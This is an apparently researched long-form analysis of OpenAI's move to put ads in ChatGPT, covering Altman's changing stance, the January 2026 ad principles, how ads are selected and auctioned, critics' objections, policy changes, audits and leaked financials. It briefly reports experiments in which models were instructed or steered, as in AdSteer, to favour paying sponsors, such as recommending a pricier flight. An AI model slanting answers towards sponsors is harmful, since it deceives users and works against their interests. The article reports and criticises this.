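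Companies can also promote a sponsor without naming it in the model's instructions. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to blend ads into an answer as the model writes it. A language model chooses each piece of text according to a set of probabilities. Once the model has begun to write a sponsor's name, AdSteer can raise the probability of the pieces that complete it, then reduce its influence so that the rest of the sentence reads naturally. A user who asks how to improve their analytical writing might then get an answer that mentions a sponsor's grammar checker.

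Lin and colleagues present this as a way to pay for free or cheap access to AI. Their system records each completed mention with billing information, so a company using it would know which words were sponsored and could label them. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that such labels would do little to weaken the ad.

### Ads kept apart from the answer

Most of these experiments put the sponsor into the model's instructions or its output, but OpenAI says its ads run on systems separate from the chat model. The experiments show what could happen if OpenAI let advertisers influence its answers, but they are not evidence that it has done so. None tested a labelled ad below an answer that the advertiser had not influenced. The nearest comparison is the chatbot that described sponsored books neutrally, but it placed them among its own recommendations and did not label them.

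Other AI companies also usually kept ads separate from answers when Qiu and Mei reviewed AI advertising in May 2026. Microsoft, for example, placed ads below Copilot's answers. Xu and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which the model finishes its answer before a separate system inserts ads that the company has already checked. Users can then see which words an advertiser has paid for, so the argument about hidden influence does not apply to the ad itself.

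A visible ad can still work against the person who sees it. An article from the University of Sydney (2026), published soon after OpenAI's announcement, described a hypothetical user who asks ChatGPT how to wind down after a stressful day and gets an ad for alcohol delivery. ChatGPT's answer might be excellent and the ad clearly labeled, but the harm would come from showing that offer to that person at that moment. OpenAI had not yet given details of which products it would allow.

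Separating ads from answers also does not remove OpenAI's own interest in what people talk about. Qiu and Mei distinguish four kinds of commercial influence: mentioning a product, describing a type of product favourably, leading people towards an action such as a purchase, and gradually changing what they want. Labels work best for product mentions. But a company that matches ads to conversations earns more when people talk about things they could buy, even if no advertiser influences the answers. Suppose ChatGPT became slightly more likely to suggest buying a new bicycle instead of repairing the old one. No brand would have paid for that advice, so there would be nothing to label. To detect the change, outsiders would need to know how ChatGPT would have answered if it had never carried ads.

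## How Altman's stated view softened before the announcement

In the year or so before OpenAI announced ads, Altman went from hoping the company would not need them to expecting it to try them. He may have formed a better opinion of ads, or he may only have become more willing to use something he still disliked. His public remarks contain some evidence for both. He continued to reject ads that change ChatGPT's answers.

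### Friar's interview and her correction

In an interview published by the Financial Times on 2 December 2024, Sarah Friar said OpenAI wanted to be thoughtful about "when and where" it introduced ads. Tech.co's *Are Ads Coming to ChatGPT?* interpreted this to mean that ads were coming and only the timing was undecided. OpenAI then told reporters that ads were an "if" and not a "when", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says ads aren't coming soon*.

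Friar said in a follow-up statement that OpenAI had no active plans for ads, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Considers Ads, Wants to Be 'Thoughtful' About Serving Them With Chat Responses*. She added that the existing business was growing fast and that OpenAI was open to other sources of income in future. A company representative gave Axios much the same answer, as reported in *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024).

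The correction is compatible with the interview, since a company can consider an idea without planning to carry it out. Friar had also told the Financial Times that she did not rule ads out but saw easier ways to earn more from the existing business. Tech.co reports that she mentioned two drawbacks of advertising, which were that the income rises and falls with the economy and that a company can be torn between its users and its advertisers, an objection Altman himself had raised.

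OpenAI was less convincing when it said that any advertising experience among its recent hires was a coincidence. Friar, the chief financial officer, had called it "good news" that the chief product officer, Kevin Weil, came from Instagram, because he knew how introducing ads works. OpenAI may have hired Weil for other reasons, but Friar had clearly thought about how his experience could help.

The Financial Times also reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's executives were divided over ads and that Altman was warming to the idea. Tech.co and ITPro repeat this, but both rely on the Financial Times report, so neither independently confirms it. If the sources were right, Altman had begun to soften in private about six months before he said anything positive about ads in public.

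### A lower bar in March 2025

Ben Thompson of Stratechery made the business case for ads to Altman in March 2025. He argued that most people won't pay for software, even when it is clearly worth the money, and that advertisers could pay instead. He also thought ChatGPT would be very good at choosing which ads to show, because people tell it so much about what they want, and that OpenAI was already late in adding them.

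In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech Company*, Thompson said that serving billions of people meant advertising, and Altman first replied, "I hope not". He added that he was not dogmatic about ads or opposed to them if there was a good reason. He said he was more excited about charging a lot of money for an automated software engineer than about making "some number of dimes" from ads.

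He also preferred an affiliate fee. People were already using Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to decide what to buy. Altman suggested charging about 2% of the price when someone bought a product the tool had found, but never taking money to change which products it listed.

Altman's opinion of ads had hardly changed since Harvard. In March 2025 he told Thompson that he didn't like them much and that other ways to make money were higher on OpenAI's list. But his condition for using them was looser. At Harvard, ads had to be the only way to reach everybody. Now he asked only for a good reason, and later in the interview he said he was open-minded about "whatever we need to do". A shortage of money could be a good reason even if ads weren't the only way to reach everybody. He was speaking off the cuff both times, so he may not have meant to revise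 his position.

### A first good word for ads

In June 2025, on OpenAI's podcast, Altman praised ads as someone who enjoyed seeing them, apparently for the first time in public. The financial site Barchart quotes him calling Instagram's ads "kinda cool" and saying he was "not totally against" advertising in ChatGPT. Fifteen months earlier, he had complained to Fridman about the ads on Facebook, which has the same owner as Instagram.

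Altman also spoke more favorably of Google. He said he had loved its search engine even when it carried lots of ads, though he thought it had since got worse, and that a company could clearly make its money from ads and still be good. Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot* sets these remarks beside his earlier ones. By June, he thought a little better of ads and was a little more willing to use them.

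Altman still objected to paid answers as strongly as before. He said it would be "a trust-destroying moment" if OpenAI changed the model's output to favour whoever paid most. He suggested putting ads outside the answer, perhaps in a sidebar or below it, and said any ad product would face a very high burden of proof. Users would have to find the ads really useful, and it would have to be clear that the ads did not affect what the model wrote.

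Barchart describes Altman's remarks as a statement that OpenAI would never let advertisers alter its answers. In the remarks it quotes, he said that doing so would feel really bad and that he would hate it as a user, which is a strong opinion but not a commitment. The article also ends with his line about not liking ads that much and dates it to the previous month. He said it to Thompson in March, before he praised Instagram, so the wrong date makes his dislike look more recent than it was.

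### The head of ChatGPT was more reluctant

Two months later Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, sounded less open to ads than Altman. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, Heath asked him whether ChatGPT would ever have ads. Turley would not rule them out, but he said that "maybe ChatGPT just isn't an ads-y product", because it had to serve its users' goals so directly. He thought it was special because it gave people the best answer for them, with "no other stakeholder in the middle".

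Turley was also confident about subscriptions. He said OpenAI had introduced them to turn people away when it could not keep the site running, and only later found how well they fitted its users' interests. Newer customers usually bring in less revenue as a product matures, he said, but ChatGPT's recent users were bringing in at least as much as earlier ones. He mentioned Netflix as a subscription service that probably had far more customers. When Heath pointed out that Netflix has ads, Turley replied that it does now.

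Turley could imagine considering ads in a market where people were unwilling to pay and OpenAI still wanted to offer them its best models. That condition is close to what Altman said in 2024, and narrower than the "good reason" Altman asked for in March. Turley preferred that OpenAI take a cut of purchases, which it was discussing with sellers. His main worry about the commission was that users might think it affected ChatGPT's recommendations even if it did not.

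In August 2025, five months before the announcement, the person in charge of ChatGPT, Turley, was still talking about ads as a possibility for certain places. That makes it less likely that OpenAI had firmly decided on them by then. He may have known more than he said, since few executives would announce an unfinished product in a podcast interview.

### Why Altman came to like Instagram's ads

Altman gave his fullest explanation in October, when he told Thompson that Instagram's ads had made him think, "okay, maybe ads don't always suck". He said he had discovered and bought a number of things through them. He had previously seen other internet ads as "sort of like a tax", according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay and the AI Buildout*. Thompson brought up Instagram first, having just bought a lot for his own house through its ads, but Altman had already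 made the same point in June.

On a podcast from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Altman explained how Instagram's ads differ from Google's. When he searches on Google, he already knows what he is looking for, and the first ordinary result is probably better than the ad, so the ad is an annoyance. Instagram's ads show him things he would never have thought to search for. This difference explains how someone could hate most ads and like a few.

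In the same conversation, Altman still called ads "somewhat distasteful, but not a non-starter". He also repeated his warning about paid recommendations, this time using a coffee machine as the example. Search Engine Land reports that after OpenAI launched Pulse, a personal assistant, he had told reporters that the company approached ads with "great caution".

In March, Altman hoped to avoid ads. But in an interview for Conversations with Tyler on 17 October, he told Tyler Cowen that they were "something we'll try at some point", though he did not think they were OpenAI's biggest revenue opportunity. When Thompson asked about Sora, OpenAI's AI video app, Altman said that no ad model could cover the cost of people making funny clips to send to three friends, and that some users would have to pay for each video.

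Instagram gave Altman a reason to drop his complaint about taste, but it has little bearing on his complaint about incentives. Someone can like what they buy through an Instagram ad while the company still gains from keeping them on the app longer. In the same October interview, Altman said economic incentives had pulled social products towards entertainment. He did not name advertising as the cause, but most of those products make their money from it. He never explained why ads would affect ChatGPT differently, apart from saying OpenAI had a strong incentive to protect its users' trust.

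### What OpenAI was preparing

While Altman was making these remarks, OpenAI was working on ways to earn money from non-paying users. The evidence for this work varies widely in quality.

| What OpenAI did | When | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hired advertising specialists from Google and Meta | By December 2024 | Unnamed sources, plus LinkedIn profiles that the Financial Times examined |
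| Forecast $1 billion from free users in 2026 | By April 2025 | Internal documents that The Information saw |
| Put Fidji Simo in charge of its products | By October 2025 | Altman, on the record |
| Looked for someone to lead an ads team | During 2025 | A trade-press report that names no source |
| Designed ads for a sidebar | By November 2025 | Press reports of internal designs |
| Postponed advertising | 2 December 2025 | Press accounts of a message to staff |

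Readers can partly verify the hiring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Weighing the Addition of Ads to AI Products* explains how the Financial Times combined its sources with public profiles. Digital Watch's *OpenAI considers ads amid financial pressure* names one recruit, the former Google advertising executive Shivakumar Venkataraman. LinkedIn can confirm where people used to work, but not what OpenAI hired them to do.

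MarTech's *ChatGPT with ads* reports that OpenAI expected "free user monetization" to bring in $1 billion in 2026, about 3% of its expected revenue, and nearly $25 billion by 2029, about a fifth. The 2029 figure is nearly seven times OpenAI's total 2024 revenue, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark about dimes only a month before the forecast became public.

OpenAI had not published these figures. The Decoder says they came from internal documents, and TipRanks says the company had given projections to current and possible investors, which gave it a reason to be optimistic. TipRanks also says the phrase "likely" refers to money from people who don't pay. That could include ads, but it could equally include the affiliate fees that Altman preferred. The forecast therefore shows that OpenAI meant to earn money from free users, but not how.

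Altman told Stratechery in October that Simo had joined recently and that he was handing the product work over to her. She had previously run the grocery-delivery company Instacart, where she oversaw the creation of its advertising business, according to PPC Land (2026). The same article says she interviewed candidates to lead a team that would bring ads to ChatGPT. If she did, OpenAI had gone well beyond considering the idea, but the article does not identify its source for the interviews.

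PPC Land also points to a September 2025 job listing for an engineer to build tools for managing ad campaigns. The listing is weaker evidence than it looks because the engineer would have helped OpenAI buy ads for its own products on other companies' platforms. PPC Land suggests that OpenAI could later have turned the tools into a service for other advertisers.

In his "code red" directive of 2 December, Altman postponed ads, Pulse, and AI agents for health and shopping so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. PPC Land says that OpenAI delayed ads several times during 2025, but its timeline lists only this delay. The delay suggests that Altman thought the quality of ChatGPT was more urgent than ads. It doesn't suggest that he had doubts about running them, since he also postponed projects he had no known objection to. OpenAI announced the ads about six weeks after the directive.

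### Did good ads persuade him?

Search Engine Land says Altman's tone changed because OpenAI was hiring people to turn ChatGPT into an ad platform. Its evidence is that the two happened at about the same time, but they would also have coincided if Altman had changed his mind first and then approved the hiring.

The order of events gives some support to the idea that OpenAI was preparing for ads before Altman's view softened. The company had hired advertising specialists by December 2024 and was forecasting income from free users by April 2025. Altman's first known praise for Instagram's ads came in June. He could easily have mentioned them in March, when Thompson told him that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also disliked ads, but he said only that he liked OpenAI's current business. He also made no exception for Instagram's ads in the Harvard talk, though Instagram had carried them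 for years by then. This doesn't rule out a sincere change of mind. Altman has not said when he started buying things through Instagram, and people often don't mention relevant opinions.

The first ads in ChatGPT also give some reason to doubt that Instagram changed Altman's mind. He liked Instagram's ads because they showed him things he had not thought of looking for, but OpenAI's January announcement described ads matched to the user's current conversation. Someone who asks ChatGPT about coffee machines and sees an ad for one is in much the same position as someone searching on Google, where Altman found ads annoying. OpenAI did say that its ads would help people discover things they might otherwise have missed, so they bear some resemblance to Instagram's.

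However, Altman would probably have sounded more enthusiastic if he had been preparing the public for a decision he had already made. In the autumn of 2025 he was still calling ads distasteful, and he told both Thompson and Cowen that he did not know what an ad in ChatGPT would look like. Turley had been doubtful in August.

On the available evidence, OpenAI probably began preparing for ads before Altman was persuaded, though he may genuinely like Instagram's ads. A dated internal decision to build an ads product would show which came first, especially alongside messages in which he discussed Instagram with colleagues. The full forecast would also help if it showed how much of the $1 billion OpenAI expected from ads and how much from commissions. No such decision or breakdown appears to be public.

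OpenAI may not have needed to persuade Altman, since he could leave ads to someone else. Thompson had joked in March that Zuckerberg dealt with his dislike of ads by finding someone else to run them. When Cowen asked in October what ads in ChatGPT would look like, Altman said he was good at not doing things he didn't want to do, and that the company's product chief would figure it out.

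## The January 2026 announcement and the promise that ads do not affect answers

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's product chief, wrote the 16 January 2026 post in which the company announced ads. She presented them as a way to let more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Most of the post describes the restrictions OpenAI would put on the ads.

### What the post promised

OpenAI planned to test ads on logged-in adults in the United States who used the Free or Go plan. An ad would appear at the bottom of an answer when an advertiser had something relevant to the conversation. In one mock-up, ChatGPT suggests recipes for a Mexican dinner party, and a labelled ad for hot sauce appears below them. Users could find out why they were seeing an ad, or dismiss it and give a reason.

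The company said it would show no ads in accounts whose owners said they were under 18, or whose owners it predicted to be. It also ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Simo then listed five principles:

- **Mission alignment:** OpenAI pursues advertising to support its mission and make AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence:** Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
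- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- **Choice and control:** Users can turn off personalisation, clear the data used for ads, and always have some way to avoid ads.
- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

Neither Simo nor OpenAI's February launch post mentioned that Altman had called ads a last resort. Altman does not appear to have addressed the remark in public since. In a February post responding to Anthropic's commercials, he wrote that "we believe everyone deserves to use AI", according to the news site AIChief. He did not explain in that post or in his January post on X whether OpenAI had tried the alternatives he preferred.

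### Altman's objections and OpenAI's principles

The principles still answer most of what Altman had said against ads, though each answer leaves something open.

| Altman's objection | OpenAI's principle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers might influence the answers | Answer independence | Outsiders cannot see how OpenAI trains ChatGPT |
| People who don't pay may be "the product" | Conversation privacy | OpenAI uses conversations to choose ads |
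| Ads set a company's incentives against its users' | Long-term value | OpenAI still earns more when people click more ads |
| Users may not know who is influencing them | Labels and separation | A labelled ad can still lead someone to a worse purchase |

The promise not to sell data leaves the largest gap. OpenAI can show a furniture shop's ad to people planning a renovation without letting the shop see their conversations. The shop receives only totals, such as views and clicks. This keeps the promise, but the shop has still paid to reach people because of what they told ChatGPT. Altman was glad to avoid this kind of arrangement when he said that paying for ChatGPT meant he was not the product.

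Simo's post said ads would depend on what the user was discussing at the time, though it also mentioned personalisation. When the test began on 9 February, OpenAI said it was matching ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. Users who turn personalisation off can still see ads matched to the current conversation.

After a user clicks an ad, OpenAI can also receive information from the advertiser. Sellers can add OpenAI's code to their websites to report when a visitor buys something. In April, the technology site AI Beat (2026) examined this system and found that clicking an ad stored a tracking cookie whether or not the user had agreed to one. Users could avoid the tracking only by not clicking. The privacy principle limits what OpenAI shares with advertisers but sets no comparable limit on the data it collects from them.

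Simo argued that starting with these principles would let OpenAI "align our incentives with what people want from ChatGPT". This overstates what the principles can do. A rule against optimising for time spent can stop staff from making longer conversations a goal, but OpenAI still gains from them.

### How OpenAI chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the system's main steps.

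1. **Search.** The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts about similar things have similar numbers, so the system can quickly find ads for places to stay in Lisbon.
2. **Nomination.** A language model that OpenAI has trained for this job interprets the conversation and puts forward possible ads. It considers several messages together, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, so a follow-up such as "somewhere cheaper" would still count as part of the search for a hotel.
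3. **Checks.** Other software checks whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to interest the user. It also applies OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting, keeps campaigns within their budgets and removes duplicates.
4. **Auction.** An auction, and not the language model, settles which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. **Display.** After a last check for ads that are unsuitable or too late, the winning ad appears below the reply. Another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

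Advertisers influence the matching through the text of their ads, their web pages and "context hints", which describe the conversations they hope to appear beside. According to its help page for advertisers, OpenAI runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The page does not give a formula, but in the usual version the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins:

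score = bid × relevance

price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose the first hotel bids $5 per click and has a relevance of 0.4, while the second bids $3 and has a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the second hotel wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50. The first hotel could win by bidding more than $6. These bids are realistic, since OpenAI suggests that advertisers paying by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

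The weighting favours ads that fit the conversation, but a hotel's ad can fit well even if the hotel isn't the best choice. At the launch, OpenAI said that if several advertisers were available, it would show the most relevant one first. But in this kind of auction, a less relevant advertiser can win by bidding more.

The ad system runs on services, models and code separate from those that write ChatGPT's replies, so a fault in it doesn't delay an answer. It receives the conversation, but OpenAI says it does not send the ads back to the chat model. If a user asks what an ad is about, the model replies that it doesn't know, according to the website Stellar Moments' summary of OpenAI's podcast. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) quotes Asad Awan, who works on OpenAI's ads, telling reporters that the ads "do not influence the core organic model".

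If this description is accurate, OpenAI is not using the method in the experiments that Maier and colleagues repeated, in which instructions to favour sponsors led many models to recommend the more expensive flight. But ads could still influence answers more slowly through training, which happens before any conversation and is the main way OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behaviour. If OpenAI trained the model to prefer answers that tend to produce clicks on ads, the answers would change even if the ad system stayed separate and never sent the model anything.

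No public evidence suggests that OpenAI has tilted ChatGPT's answers towards a product, and doing so would break its promise that answers depend on what is most helpful. But users couldn't easily detect a slight tilt. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, drawing on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that people can't check for one without access to OpenAI's training data and methods.

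### An honest answer with an ad below it

OpenAI can keep its promise that ads do not affect answers even if an ad changes what a user buys. For example, ChatGPT might recommend the best hotel in Lisbon for a traveller, who then books a noisier room at another hotel because an ad below the answer offers 20% off.

Altman had accepted this risk by June 2025, when he suggested putting ads outside the answer. The traveller can compare the two hotels, which would be much harder if ChatGPT recommended the sponsor's hotel. But the promise covers only ChatGPT's advice, so the ad can still affect which hotel the traveller books.

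Ads in ChatGPT usually come from companies that its answer does not cite. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* analysed 50,006 commercial prompts and found ads on about 26% of them. The advertiser was one of the answer's cited sources in 3.63% of placements. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports a higher share, 11.53%, for Google's AI Mode.

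The low overlap is what one would expect if ads had no effect on answers, but it is weak evidence because ChatGPT can recommend a company without citing its website. SE Ranking also sells a tool for tracking these ads, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them.

Placing ads below answers gives OpenAI another conflict of interest that labels can't remove. A user who gets everything they need from the answer has less reason to click the ad. Altman had made the same criticism of Google's ads.

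### Ads that answer questions

Simo's post included a second mock-up, in which a user planning a trip to Santa Fe sees an ad for holiday cottages and can ask questions about them. OpenAI has since built two versions of this idea, and the promise that ads do not affect answers applies differently to each.

The first is an "Ask ChatGPT" button. The trade publication MediaPost reported that the button lets the model see the ad and comment on the product, using what it knows about the user. Simo said on a podcast that she thought this would "reinforce neutrality". She has a point, because a user who learns from ChatGPT that the cottages are overpriced is better off than one who sees an ordinary ad.

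But pressing the button also gives the advertiser's material to the model that writes the answers, so the separation between the two systems no longer guarantees that the answers are independent. Their independence then depends on whether ChatGPT will criticise a product whose maker is paying OpenAI, and no independent test of its replies appears to be public.

In September 2026, OpenAI began testing the second version, Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that people who click an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by the business. The agent's replies are advertising, so a promise about ChatGPT's own answers does not cover them.

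These conversations are less troubling than hidden promotion because users choose to open them and can know who the sponsor is. They could still be very persuasive, as the chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment were even when the sponsored books were labeled. Users might also trust the agent partly because they trust ChatGPT. OpenAI's rules let it remove ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice closely enough to mislead people, but an agent that people talk to inside ChatGPT will still resemble it to some extent.

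### Battelle on the rights OpenAI kept

John Battelle, who was writing about Google's ads in 2007, responded in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) the day after the US test began. He thought the ads themselves looked "harmless enough", compared them to the first ads on Google and Facebook, and expected a far more sophisticated business to grow out of them.

He objected mainly to the wording of the pledges. OpenAI would not sell people's data, he wrote, but it would "lease it in aggregate and target you personally". He thought the promise that ads would not affect answers left a large loophole, because OpenAI kept the right to add new formats, new ways to buy ads and new ways for businesses to interact with users.

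Taken literally, the clause is narrower than Battelle suggests, because it lets OpenAI change the advertising but not the answers. Right after the clause, under the heading "What will always remain true", OpenAI repeats that answers will stay independent and conversations private, and that users will keep meaningful control.

He was right that OpenAI would use the clause. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced in May that businesses could buy ads themselves and bid for clicks. By August, OpenAI had added location targeting and custom audiences, which on other platforms let advertisers reach people on their own customer lists. OpenAI had promised in February to set guardrails against narrow targeting, and whether it keeps that promise depends on how small an audience it lets advertisers choose.

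The visual ads and Sponsored Agents came in the autumn. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported, citing three unnamed people, that advertisers could also bid through two outside companies. None of these changes breaks the promise about answers, but the promise covers a smaller share of what people read in ChatGPT because of Sponsored Agents. OpenAI said in August that it would look for "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users.

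### Hitzig on the incentives

Zoë Hitzig had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the test began, and explained why in a guest essay for the New York Times, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) covered her resignation two days later.

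Hitzig was worried about what people had already told ChatGPT, including their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes her calling these conversations "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She warned that using the archive for advertising could make it possible to manipulate people. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she accepted that OpenAI needed money to run its models.

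This objection holds even if OpenAI never shows advertisers users' messages. Many people confided in ChatGPT when it had no ads, without knowing that it would later carry them. Some of those conversations could now affect which ads they see, unless they turn off the setting that lets OpenAI use past chats for ads.

She also doubted that the principles would last. Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Criticism as ChatGPT Introduces Advertising* summarises her argument that OpenAI was building economic incentives that would eventually override them. Even if the principles were sincere in February, OpenAI could abandon them once thousands of staff and a large part of its income depended on ads. In January, the University of Sydney article had raised the question of whether voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to the business.

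OpenAI does not seem to have answered Hitzig directly. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that month that good ads could add to the product and that getting them right would take time. AIChief quotes him as saying, "So maybe give us a few months and see how it goes." Altman defended ads as a way to pay for access. Neither response addresses her argument, because she did not predict that the first ads would be bad or deny that they would pay for free use.

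### The rules that changed

OpenAI loosened one of its launch limits within about two months. In April it stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to the revision list in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026). In Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, company spokesperson Taya Christianson said OpenAI was not including ads widely in such conversations, and gave general questions about diet or exercise as examples of where they might appear.

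OpenAI has since allowed ads in more categories. As of November 2026, approved advertisers in the US can promote health insurance, medical tests, hospitals, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. Licensed lawyers in the US have been able to advertise since August, the same month that Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported that ads for legal services were still banned.

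Some rules have become stricter or more detailed. OpenAI added personal health conversations to the places where ads may not appear, and it now also lists grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship. It bans ads from debt-settlement companies and ads for alcohol, so the hypothetical alcohol delivery ad in the University of Sydney article would break its rules. These protections depend largely on automated systems to detect when someone is in trouble, and OpenAI acknowledges that no review system is perfect.

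OpenAI's launch post introduced the excluded topics with the words "During our test" and said the company would expand as its safeguards improved, so opening these categories did not break a permanent promise. But Search Engine Journal pointed out that OpenAI had updated the post three times without correcting the original statement about regulated topics. Anyone who relied on the post in August would have had the wrong idea of where ads could appear.

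ChatGPT now also shows ads to people who are not logged in. To keep ads away from children, OpenAI relies on age information from accounts and on predicted age "where available". Its help page for advertisers gives no separate rule for logged-out users.

In August OpenAI was still making its central promises in much the same words as in January: ads do not influence answers, advertisers do not see private conversations, and users control personalisation. The first limits it loosened were those on where ads may appear, which bears out part of Hitzig's prediction. We can't tell from these changes whether OpenAI will also weaken its promise about answers.

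### The evidence since the launch

On 26 March 2026, about six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It also said that people rarely dismissed ads and that the ads were becoming more relevant. It used these results to justify expanding to Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

In the statement, OpenAI gives no figures and does not say how it measures trust or whether it compared people who saw ads with similar people who did not. The comparison matters because only some eligible users were in the test at first, as AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reported in February. If OpenAI averaged its results over everyone, the average could have hidden a drop in trust among people who saw ads. At the end of August, OpenAI said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", again without giving figures.

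Better figures on trust would still not settle whether ads affect the answers. Trust would fall if people found the ads annoying or noticed bias in the answers, but a bias that nobody noticed would not lower it.

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed independent audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on 5 August. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The ads were "clearly separated" from ChatGPT's replies, which supports the part of the promise that outsiders can check most easily.

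The audit also found that accounts representing poorer people were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 in median household income, or by about a third over a $20,000 difference. The researchers could not tell why. Advertisers' targeting or differences in the simulated conversations might explain it, and the result does not establish that OpenAI set out to show poorer people more ads. They found no statistically significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

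No public evidence shows an advertiser changing one of ChatGPT's answers. SE Ranking did find ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts and 28.76% of its news and politics prompts, two areas that OpenAI's launch post had appeared to exclude. According to Search Engine Journal, these figures don't prove a violation because the prompts were commercial searches, not personal conversations about illness, and many in the news category were about newspaper subscriptions.

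To test directly whether ads affect answers, researchers would need to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times, on plans with and without ads, and count how often it recommended companies that advertise. They would have to account for the different models and limits on each plan. The comparison would also miss any bias that OpenAI had trained into the models on every plan. To detect that, researchers would need answers from before February 2026, and would have to separate the effect of advertising from OpenAI's other changes to its newer models. An auditor with access to OpenAI's training goals and internal experiments could look for the cause directly, but OpenAI has not announced such an audit.

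## Whether OpenAI had run out of other ways to pay

The ads OpenAI announced in January 2026 were literally a last resort only if the company could not have met its costs without them and had already tried the sources of income that Altman ranked above ads. One condition could hold without the other, for instance if OpenAI ran short of money before it had seriously tried charging commissions.

OpenAI's prospectus for its planned stock-market listing would settle much of this, but it is not public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026 that the company had filed a draft confidentially, which lets the US regulator review it before investors can read it. OpenAI has since moved the listing to the first half of 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). For now, outsiders must rely on leaked accounts,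 press reports and the figures OpenAI chooses to release.

### The leaked accounts for 2025

Most published figures for 2025 come from one June 2026 article by the independent journalist Ed Zitron, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. It reported the main numbers from audited statements, which the Financial Times also verified.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
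| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of supplying OpenAI's products. About $6 billion of it went to Microsoft in 2025.

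The "nearly 8X" in Zitron's headline refers to the rise in OpenAI's net loss from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. Much of that increase came from a $41.55 billion loss on changes in the value of certain financial instruments, which Zitron connects to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The operating loss excludes this item and better shows whether customers were covering the company's costs. It grew about 2.4-fold, while revenue grew 3.5-fold.

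Research and development accounts for most of the operating loss. OpenAI's other costs came to $14.8 billion, only $1.7 billion more than its revenue, so customers came fairly close to paying for the products it already had. About $10.6 billion of the research spending went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks this was probably the cost of training models. OpenAI could not have stopped training for long without losing customers to its rivals, but it had more choice over how much to spend on new models than over the cost of answering ChatGPT users' questions.

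The published figures do not separate the cost of serving free users from the cost of serving subscribers. That breakdown would be the best evidence of whether ChatGPT's free version needed ads.

### Twenty billion dollars or thirteen

OpenAI had earlier given a much higher revenue figure for 2025. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reported that the company "took in $20 billion in revenue" that year, about 50% more than the audited accounts show. Gizmodo described the same $20 billion as annualised revenue and attributed the difference to "funky business math".

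OpenAI could have reached a $20 billion run rate late in 2025 and still have had only $13.07 billion in revenue for the year. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so it exceeds the year's actual revenue whenever a company is growing. A $20 billion run rate requires $1.67 billion a month. OpenAI averaged about $1.1 billion a month over the year, but its monthly revenue was close to $2 billion by the end, according to the Financial Times, as cited in the Ars Technica article *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year*.

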